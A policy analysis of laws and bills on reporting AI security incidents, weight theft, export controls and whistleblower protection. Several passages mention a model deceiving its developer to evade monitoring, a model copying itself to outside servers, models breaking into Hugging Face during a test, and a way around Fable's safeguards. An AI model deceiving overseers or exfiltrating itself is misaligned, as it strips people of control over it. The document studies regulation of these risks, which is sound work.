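California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies the weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
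3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only deception by the model must be reported even when it causes no harm. Oddly, this means a developer might have to file a report straight away if a model tricked its monitors and copied itself to another company's servers, but not if a foreign intelligence service took the same file.

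Developers must report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The shorter deadline doesn't cover a theft that hasn't hurt anyone yet, because it applies only to events that already meet the definition of an incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year.

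New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office will publish annual reports. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have covered the theft or accidental release of weights even if no one was injured, as long as the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that narrowed the definition of a reportable event, bringing it into line with California's.

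*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Illinois also has a frontier safety law and that Representative Lori Trahan's office expects federal legislation to absorb all three laws.

Waiting for an injury makes the report late. Suppose a thief steals an unreleased model, gaining a six-month head start, and four months later uses it in an attack that injures someone. Even if the developer learns of the injury the same day, California's reporting deadline falls about four and a half months after the theft, when three quarters of the head start has passed. The developer also has to connect the injury to its stolen model, which may be difficult.

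### The European Union

The EU AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US threshold. The provider must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A theft of weights doesn't by itself meet this definition.

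The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act, goes further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, which explicitly includes exfiltration of the weights by a person or by the model itself. They have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. If the incident continues, they send an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

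The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far more than in California. But the fines are for breaking the Act, and the Code's rule on weights goes beyond the Act's definition of a serious incident, so it is unclear whether the Commission could fine a company for not reporting a theft that had hurt nobody. Neither the Act nor the Code requires the company to publish its incident reports.

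### What must a listed company tell investors?

Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has required most companies with shares listed in the US to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule applies to Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and has applied to Anthropic since it went public in November 2026.

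The four-day deadline runs from when the company decides the incident is material, not from when it discovers the incident, though it can't delay that decision unreasonably. The company has to describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details that would hinder its response. The SEC has made clear that an accidental exposure can count as an incident, so a packaging error isn't automatically exempt.

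Of these rules, only this one makes individual incidents public, but its purpose is to protect investors. A leak of questions and answers about making biological weapons might be dangerous without much affecting the share price. A large company could also conclude that losing one of its many models wasn't material, even if a thief could do a lot of damage with it.

### How would the federal bills change this?

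As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main AI reporting bills. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, would remove the requirement for injury. Any unauthorised access to, change to or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, as would a loss of control, with or without injury. The developer would have to report the incident confidentially to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If an incident, including a theft, posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. Each day of delay would be a separate violation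 with a penalty of up to $1 million.

The definition is broad enough to cover some trivial events. An engineer who opened a restricted folder of weights out of curiosity would trigger a report, even without copying anything. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer, so many minor reports could slow the response to a serious one. A short form for use when nobody copied or changed the weights would probably solve this.

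The July text also has gaps. It covers only models that someone has made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce. A model that employees already use for their work probably qualifies, because the bill elsewhere covers risks from internal use, but one still in training may not. A partly trained model may also fall below the 10^26 threshold. If a thief copies the weights when a training run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations is 60% complete, the stolen version has been trained with only 0.96 × 10^26, and the developer could argue that it wasn't yet a frontier model.

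The bill might not have covered the contractors' unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview either, because they didn't get access to the weights.

Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers over catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026). On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a version that would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If the new version keeps July's definition of an incident, the federal rule would probably replace California's injury requirement. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text was still unreleased on 29 November, so the July version remains the best guide to what would count as an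 incident. The revision has lost some support. Obernolte, a Republican, isn't formally backing it, though Trahan says they are still talking, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced on 25 June according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), would also cover thefts that injure no one. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department if someone stole model weights or accessed them without authorisation. Commerce would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The duties would apply only to models that Commerce had designated as capable enough to pose significant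 risks. If a thief took a new model before Commerce had designated it, the developer might not have to report the theft.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran also sponsors with Representative Ted Lieu, would give companies 15 days to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. The two introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast points out that it applies to systems that companies offer to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. The bill probably wouldn't cover the theft of an unreleased model either, because the company wouldn't yet be offering it to third parties.

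Senator Mark Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, has the broadest definition of an incident. It includes any event that materially increases the ability to manipulate an AI system in order to undermine its security. A leaked filter or list of detection thresholds could well qualify. But reporting would be voluntary. Companies, researchers and civil society groups could share incidents with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which would keep the reports confidential and add anonymised descriptions to a public database.

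Anthropic has drafted a bill that would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and give outside evaluators 72 hours to report certain imminent risks, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would override some state laws on incident reporting.

### Two leaks under every set of rules

Suppose a large US-listed AI company discovers at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 that an intruder has copied the weights of an unreleased model. Nobody has been hurt. The company has signed the EU Code and plans to sell the model in Europe.

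In a second case, the same company makes a packaging error like the one that exposed Claude Code. This time the package includes the harness code, a trained filter, the thresholds for reviewing accounts and tests for dangerous abilities, but no weights. The table assumes Congress has passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act and the other two bills unchanged, and that all three are in effect.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Stolen weights | Leaked code and safety tooling |
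|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | No duty | No duty |
| New York, RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | No duty | No duty |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office | By 6 March | Probably no duty |
| SEC rule | The public | Four business days after the company decides the theft is material | Same, but less likely to be material |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Department | By noon on 4 March, if the model was in use | No duty |
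| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Commerce Department | By 8 March, if Commerce had designated the model | Probably no duty |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (bill) | NIST | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Without the federal bills, the company would tell the AI Office about the stolen weights within five days and tell no US safety agency. If it decided on Friday 5 March that the theft was material, it would have until Thursday 11 March to tell investors. US officials might therefore first learn about the theft of an American model from the EU or from a stock-market filing. A private company that hadn't signed the Code might not have to tell anyone.

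In Europe, the duties can cover an unreleased model, because the Commission's guidelines apply them from the start of its main training run. But a company that meant to keep the model for purely internal use could argue that the Act didn't apply to it at all.

In the second case, the company may well have no duty to tell anyone. The EU Code might apply if someone had taken the material in a serious break-in involving the model, but a packaging error is harder to fit into its wording. The securities rule would apply only if investors were likely to care about the leak.

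Some older laws could fill part of the gap. If the package contained personal data, the EU's data protection law would normally give the company 72 hours to tell a regulator, and US states have their own breach laws. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software sold in Europe to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. That could cover a flaw that someone found in the leaked harness, but only after the attacks had started. None of these laws covers whether a filter or a safety test still works.

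Several groups would have good reason to want to know about a leak of safety tooling. Another developer might use a filter similar to the leaked one, which attackers could now study in private. A government evaluator might have contributed questions to the leaked tests and would need to replace them before testing the next model. A duty to report such leaks confidentially would be useful if it covered only material that the company or an evaluator still relied on. Extending it to all source code would probably produce many reports of little value.

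Suppliers create another gap, because these AI rules put the duty to report on the company that develops or provides the model. For example, they wouldn't have required the training-data supplier Mercor to report its breach. When a supplier is breached, a 72-hour deadline starts only when the developer finds out. If the supplier takes 30 days to tell the developer, the government may not hear until day 33. Developers could shorten this delay by requiring suppliers to notify them within a day.

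Slow detection has the same effect. If detection took nine or ten days, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026, even a 72-hour rule would allow 12 or 13 days between the first attempt and the report.

### Should the first report be confidential?

Public notice in the first few days can help an attacker. An intruder who reads that the company has discovered the break-in may destroy evidence or hurry to copy the rest of the file. An announcement also confirms to other criminals and intelligence services that a stolen copy exists.

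Attackers can use disclosure rules to extort their victims. In November 2023 the ransomware gang ALPHV complained to the SEC that its victim MeridianLink, a software company, hadn't reported the gang's attack. Companies didn't yet have to comply with the SEC's new disclosure rule, so the complaint had little legal force, but it put pressure on MeridianLink.

A confidential report avoids most of this, and it lets an agency compare incidents across companies. Three developers might each see one failed login from the same address and dismiss it, while an agency that received all three reports could recognise a campaign. Early reports will often contain mistakes. The FRONTIER Act would let developers amend theirs, and Moran's bill allows a first report followed by more complete ones.

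The reports are also worth stealing, because together they would show which companies had been easiest to attack. In January 2024 hackers broke into an online system where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept chemical plants' security assessments. The agency found no evidence that data had been taken but warned the plants that the hackers might have had access to it. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of Gina Raimondo, then head of the Commerce Department, which would receive reports under two of the bills.

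Each additional recipient adds to the risk that the reports will be stolen. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to limit access to people who need the information, but it would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports. If each office had a 1% chance per year of losing them to hackers, independently of the others, the annual chance of at least one theft would rise from 1% with a single federal office to about 40% with all 50 states added. The real figures are unknown, but it would be safer to let state officials read the reports on a federal system than to send out copies.

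Keeping the first report short would help too. The FRONTIER Act requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, though the Under Secretary could add to this list. A thief could not learn how to repeat the attack from these three items. The EU Code requires a fuller account, including the chain of events that led to the incident. Officials who need that much detail early could inspect the records at the company.

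Confidentiality harms people outside the agency and the company. Customers can't replace a stolen password if they don't know it was stolen, and hospitals and software maintainers can't prepare for an attacker with a stronger model. A company may also use security as an excuse to hide its carelessness. The agency could let this happen, particularly if it was embarrassed about missing earlier warnings.

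The securities rule partly addresses this by allowing public notice to be delayed for a limited time. The US Attorney General can postpone a company's disclosure for up to 30 days if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and can then extend the delay. In April 2024, AT&T learned that hackers had copied records of calls and texts from nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved two delays, and the company disclosed the theft 12 weeks after learning of it, on 12 July.

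Twelve weeks would be a long time to keep quiet about stolen weights. If the thief has a six-month lead in general abilities, defenders would lose nearly half of that time to prepare. The thief already knows about the theft, so after the first few weeks secrecy mostly keeps everyone else uninformed. A better rule might be for the company to tell the government within 72 hours and warn customers as soon as there is something they can do. It would then tell the public once it had closed the intruder's route, and within 30 days at most unless officials could justify an extension.

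Anonymised annual summaries aren't a good substitute for public notice. The FRONTIER Act's first summary would be due by 1 January 2028, so the public might not learn of a theft soon after the law passed for a year. The anonymity may not last either, because few companies train models above the 10^26 threshold. If a summary listed a single theft of weights, journalists would probably soon work out which company it was. That company would then face most of the publicity of a named disclosure, even though its customers had received no early warning.

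## What can governments do that companies cannot?

After a thief takes its model weights, a company can sue, close accounts and ask platforms for help. A government can also search homes, imprison people, freeze bank accounts, stop exports and spy on foreign intelligence services. Even with these powers, it cannot reliably delete a file from a computer abroad. Governments can probably do the most good after a theft by warning the likely victims and helping them protect themselves, although this has only partly worked.

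### Prosecuting the thief

The best-known US prosecution over stolen AI secrets is the case against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026). The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but they don't appear to have included model weights.

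In January 2024 the FBI searched Ding's home, which Google had no power to do, and seized his devices. Prosecutors charged him that March, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. He faced up to 10 years in prison for each trade-secret count and 15 for each espionage count.

On 20 August, a judge threw out all seven espionage convictions, which made up half of the verdict, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge, Vince Chhabria, found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended this while copying the files, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding applied to a talent programme backed by the Chinese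 government, but only in late 2023, months after the copying he was charged with had ended.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for such a serious theft. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The outcome could still change. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions and that Ding is appealing too.

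The sentence came more than four years after the first upload. By the earlier estimate, someone who steals an unreleased model gains a head start of about nine and a half months in hacking, and could use it up in about a fifth of that time. Prosecution is therefore mainly useful for deterring other insiders. But a year in prison may not deter someone who hopes to found a valuable company, and the espionage ruling suggests that a thief who sells weights to a private start-up could avoid the more serious charge.

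### Sanctions on people the courts can't reach

Prosecutors could arrest Ding because he lived in California. Lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thieves or the people who benefit are overseas, as Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* points out. Since early 2023, the US government has been able to sanction foreigners for significant thefts of trade secrets under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act.

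The State Department first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian company called Operation Zero, its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Operation Zero had brokered stolen hacking tools. In October the department sanctioned five Chinese firms: Ding's company Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. Beijing promised unspecified "necessary measures" in reply, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

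Governments can impose sanctions without a trial, which can make them faster than going to court but also makes mistakes more likely. The State Department said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing and said nobody had contacted it beforehand, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. A trial would have examined the dispute before any punishment.

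Losing access to US banks and assets can badly hurt a company with foreign investors or customers, but it would do much less harm to an intelligence service that uses stolen weights in secret.

### Export controls on model weights

Export controls require a licence before someone sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad, or in some cases shares them with a foreigner inside the country. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first such control on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly dealt with chips. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted open-weight models.

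The rule would have required developers to get a licence, with some exceptions, before sending weights abroad. Thieves wouldn't apply for one, but they would have had fewer copies to steal. However, a data centre in Virginia may be no harder to break into than one in Singapore.

The rule never had this effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that this announcement was a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies that the original rule was still legally in effect. Commerce formally withdrew the original rule in November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Holland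 & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the withdrawal included the control on weights.

The replacement rule is about chips. One provision requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau and certain other countries. A thief could run stolen weights on rented chips and stay well below that threshold, which is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running a model the size of Kimi K3 on 64 H100s, the minimum number of accelerators Moonshot recommends, would use only about a twelfth of that.

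The new rule is meant to stop companies from training advanced models, which takes far more hardware than running them. It may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it is unclear whether the Commerce Department has the authority to impose all of it.

### What did the controls on Mythos and Fable cover?

The US government has applied export controls directly to AI models once. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't screen users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos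 5 for everyone.

The controls covered people using the models through Anthropic's servers, even though those people never received the weights. This was a new interpretation of export law. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely wasn't an export if the user received no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought Commerce lacked this power. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

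Officials acted after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on a researcher's finding about a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). They weren't responding to a known theft of weights. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the technique had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. According to a report from a single source, officials also feared that a China-linked group had got into Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) notes that the letter is not public, so outsiders know its scope and reasons mostly second-hand.

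On 26 June, the US Commerce Department exempted selected organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US* (2026). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions later that month.

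The episode shows that the US government can get a hosted model shut off within hours, without going to court first. If weights were stolen, a similar order would probably do more harm than good, because defenders would lose the model while the thief kept it. The developer might also have to exclude foreign staff from its investigation. A better order would stop the developer from sending the weights to new sites but let defenders keep using the model.

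Sudden shutdowns may also push customers towards models that nobody can withdraw. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that French President Emmanuel Macron told a G7 lunch in June that this kind of off switch would damage both American companies and the economies that build on American AI. Chinese open-weight models are an obvious alternative for foreign customers who share that concern.

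### China's draft controls

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would control overseas deployment of restricted models but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

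| | US rule of January 2025 | US letter of June 2026 | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The most advanced closed models | Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | Restricted models among 23 listed technologies |
| Sending the model abroad | Licence needed, with exceptions | Licence needed | Controlled |
| Foreigners using it remotely | Not covered | Licence needed | Not covered |
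| Open releases | Not covered | Not relevant, since both models are closed | Exempt if already public, otherwise simpler licensing |
| Outcome | Never enforced, withdrawn in November 2026 | Lifted on 30 June 2026 | Not final |

China's draft resembles the January 2025 rule more than the June 2026 letter, because the draft and the rule both restrict where a model goes but do not restrict remote use. Restricting where a model goes seems a sensible way to reduce the risk of theft, but it does nothing about distillation, which depends on remote use.

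If someone leaked a restricted Chinese model, officials would have to decide whether it now counted as public and was therefore exempt from the restriction. The exemption covers technology made public through open-source releases or papers, and a leak is neither. Keeping the restriction would stop law-abiding companies from sharing the model, but it wouldn't recover the leaked copies.

### The September 2026 warning about distillation

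Intelligence agencies can learn things about foreign companies that those companies' American rivals can't, and they can publish a warning. In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which accuses six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of copying American models' abilities through distillation. It says they had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

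The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also used "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. When a provider blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another. Because they spread their requests over many providers, each provider saw only part of the activity. The agencies could combine evidence from several providers, including any incident reports, with their own intelligence.

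They recommend that US developers do three things:

1. Look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately reach their maximum usage.
2. Subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training.
3. Share information with other developers, cloud platforms and resellers.

Developers could also move customers they suspect of distilling their models to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An innocent customer with unusual habits could then get worse answers without knowing why.

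Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile. It says that DeepSeek drew on a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have been thinking of later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence allows this use. These problems are a good reason to be cautious about individual claims, but they don't refute the main accusation. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar accusations against several of the same companies, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes.

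Most of the agencies' advice wouldn't help with stolen weights. Checks on customer accounts won't catch an intruder who is copying a file from a server. Altering answers works against distillers because they keep needing new ones, but a thief with the weights can run the model on their own machines and get unaltered answers. Conversely, a cap on outgoing data that slows theft would barely affect distillation, because five billion tokens of text take up roughly 20 gigabytes, a fiftieth of the size of a 1-terabyte model, and leave as ordinary answers to customers.

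Copying through fake accounts and stealing weights also call for different responses afterwards. Public accusations could cost the six named companies customers, since they offer their models to the public, but a spy agency with stolen weights doesn't face that risk. If officials call both theft, they may mistake progress against fake accounts for progress in protecting weights. The advice that applies best to both is for companies to share information, since several developers may face the same intruder.

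### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

The closest precedent for a stolen hacking model is the loss of the NSA's hacking tools. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them online. One tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing and could take over a computer without its user clicking on anything. Nakashima and Timberg reported in the *Washington Post* in May 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft.

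Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May, attackers whom the US later linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

The owners of those computers had 59 days to install the patch. In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals and other services, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017). The health service's technology agency had told them to patch their systems in March and April. Microsoft released a public patch for Windows XP, which it no longer supported, only after the attack had begun. The damage could have been much worse if a security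 researcher, Marcus Hutchins, hadn't registered a web address that turned out to stop the program from spreading.

The NSA's private warning still helped a lot, because it gave Microsoft time to prepare a patch before criminals had the tool. A government that learns of stolen weights could similarly warn major software makers in confidence before it tells the public.

The main difference from EternalBlue, which depended on one flaw, is that no single patch can protect against a stolen model. Whoever holds a capable model can use it to search for new flaws in almost any software. Even if the model's developer finds many of the same flaws first, software makers still have to fix them and users have to install the fixes.

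Suppose the developer's copy finds 90% of the flaws that the thief would find, and 70% of vulnerable systems install each patch in time. On average, 37% of systems then remain open to each of the thief's attacks. If the developer found every flaw, the figure would fall only to 30%. If instead 90% of systems installed each patch in time, it would fall to 19%. These numbers are invented, but WannaCry also suggests that slow patching is the bigger problem, and governments are well placed to work on it. They run many of the organisations that patch slowly, and they could pay for emergency fixes to old or volunteer-maintained software.

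They would also have less time than in 2017. As the Firefox experiment showed, each published patch could help the thief attack anyone who hasn't installed it. A hospital that needs two months to update its computers should probably disconnect the oldest ones as soon as it gets a warning.

Some dangerous abilities don't involve software. If a stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon, the closest thing to a patch might be asking companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders more carefully.

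### Governments leak, and they want these abilities too

The WannaCry attack used a tool that a government had built and then lost. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the NSA's files. The hacking tools that Operation Zero bought were also meant for the US government and its allies. Peter Williams, a former executive at the defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing trade secrets in that case, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026). If officials obtained a copy of a developer's weights to test or protect them, that copy would be another target. Testing the model on the developer's servers would avoid most of that risk.

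A government may also prefer to keep a dangerous ability for itself. The NSA built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, around a flaw in Microsoft's software, and told Microsoft about the flaw only after someone else had the tool. The US has a formal process for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it secret for spying, but officials designed it to consider flaws one at a time, and a strong AI model might find thousands of them.

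An intelligence agency could try to hack the thief's computers and delete the stolen weights. It couldn't be sure that it had found every copy, and if the thief were another state's spy agency, the attack might provoke retaliation. The intelligence agency might instead watch how the thief uses the model, which would produce useful intelligence but leave hospitals and software makers without a warning. The 30-day limit on secrecy suggested earlier for companies would therefore need to apply to intelligence agencies as well.

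## Which disclosures should be protected?

AI companies learn about some of their security failures only because an outsider tells them. Anthropic, for example, needed a tip to discover that contractors were using Mythos Preview. A rule that punished every unauthorised disclosure would discourage such tips. It would also leave the public relying on each company's own account of how safe its models are.

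Four groups have good reasons to reveal or read internal details, and they need different kinds of protection. Employees who report danger need to keep their jobs, while security researchers need to know that reporting a flaw won't get them prosecuted. Journalists need the freedom to publish, and auditors need access to the internal details. Hardly anyone in these groups needs to distribute a model's weights.

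### Employees who report danger

California already protected employees who report lawbreaking, and SB 53 created new violations for them to report. Any employee of a frontier developer can now report the company to the authorities for breaking SB 53, for instance by hiding a critical safety incident. "Covered employees", whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of such incidents, can also report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

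It's unclear who counts as a "covered employee" under SB 53. The institute thinks the term could mean anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. The law leaves out contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The state can fine a company that retaliates up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of the law. A lawsuit is probably a bigger deterrent, because the employee can win damages and the law shifts much of the burden of proof to the employer.

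Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly and share the reports with its directors and officers at least quarterly, excluding any director or officer the report accuses (Tech Policy Press, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*).

These rules may not protect someone who reports a hidden theft of weights. Suppose a criminal gang steals a model that is good at hacking, and the developer tells nobody. If the theft hasn't hurt anyone yet, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report it, so staying silent breaks no rule. A covered employee could try to report a catastrophic danger instead. But the institute points out that, among cyberattacks, the definition covers only those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It excludes attacks that a person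 directs, however large. The employee would have a stronger claim to protection if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, which the definition does cover, or if the company's shares trade publicly. Hiding a material theft from investors would break federal law, and the employee could report that to the SEC.

The EU protects more people. Since August 2026 its Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers employees, contractors and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act within three to six months or the danger is imminent. However, it mainly covers breaches of the law, and it's unclear how much it would help someone who works for an American developer in California.

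In the US, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan included federal whistleblower protection in a draft bill they released in June 2026, a month before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. The draft covers contractors, but only when they report violations of federal law on AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Few federal laws deal with AI safety, so there would be few violations to report. The draft drew on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a 2025 bill whose original text is more useful for preventing leaks because it would also protect people who report a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology.

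### Can an employee hand over code or weights?

None of these laws clearly allows an employee to hand over a model's weights. California's statute protects disclosing "information" to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, but it does not list the press, according to the text on FindLaw. A test result or a page of code could well count as information.

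The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects someone who gives a trade secret to an official or a lawyer, in confidence and solely to report a suspected violation of law. This would cover code that proves a company lied to a regulator, but perhaps not code that reveals a danger that breaks no law. The EU directive excuses a disclosure if the person reasonably thought it necessary to reveal the breach, but it doesn't excuse a separate crime, such as hacking, committed to get the material.

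A rule that protects only necessary disclosures would rarely cover model weights. An official who received the weights would have to run the model to tell whether it is dangerous. The employee could instead describe the dangerous behaviour and say which test reveals it, and the official could ask the developer to run that test on its own servers.

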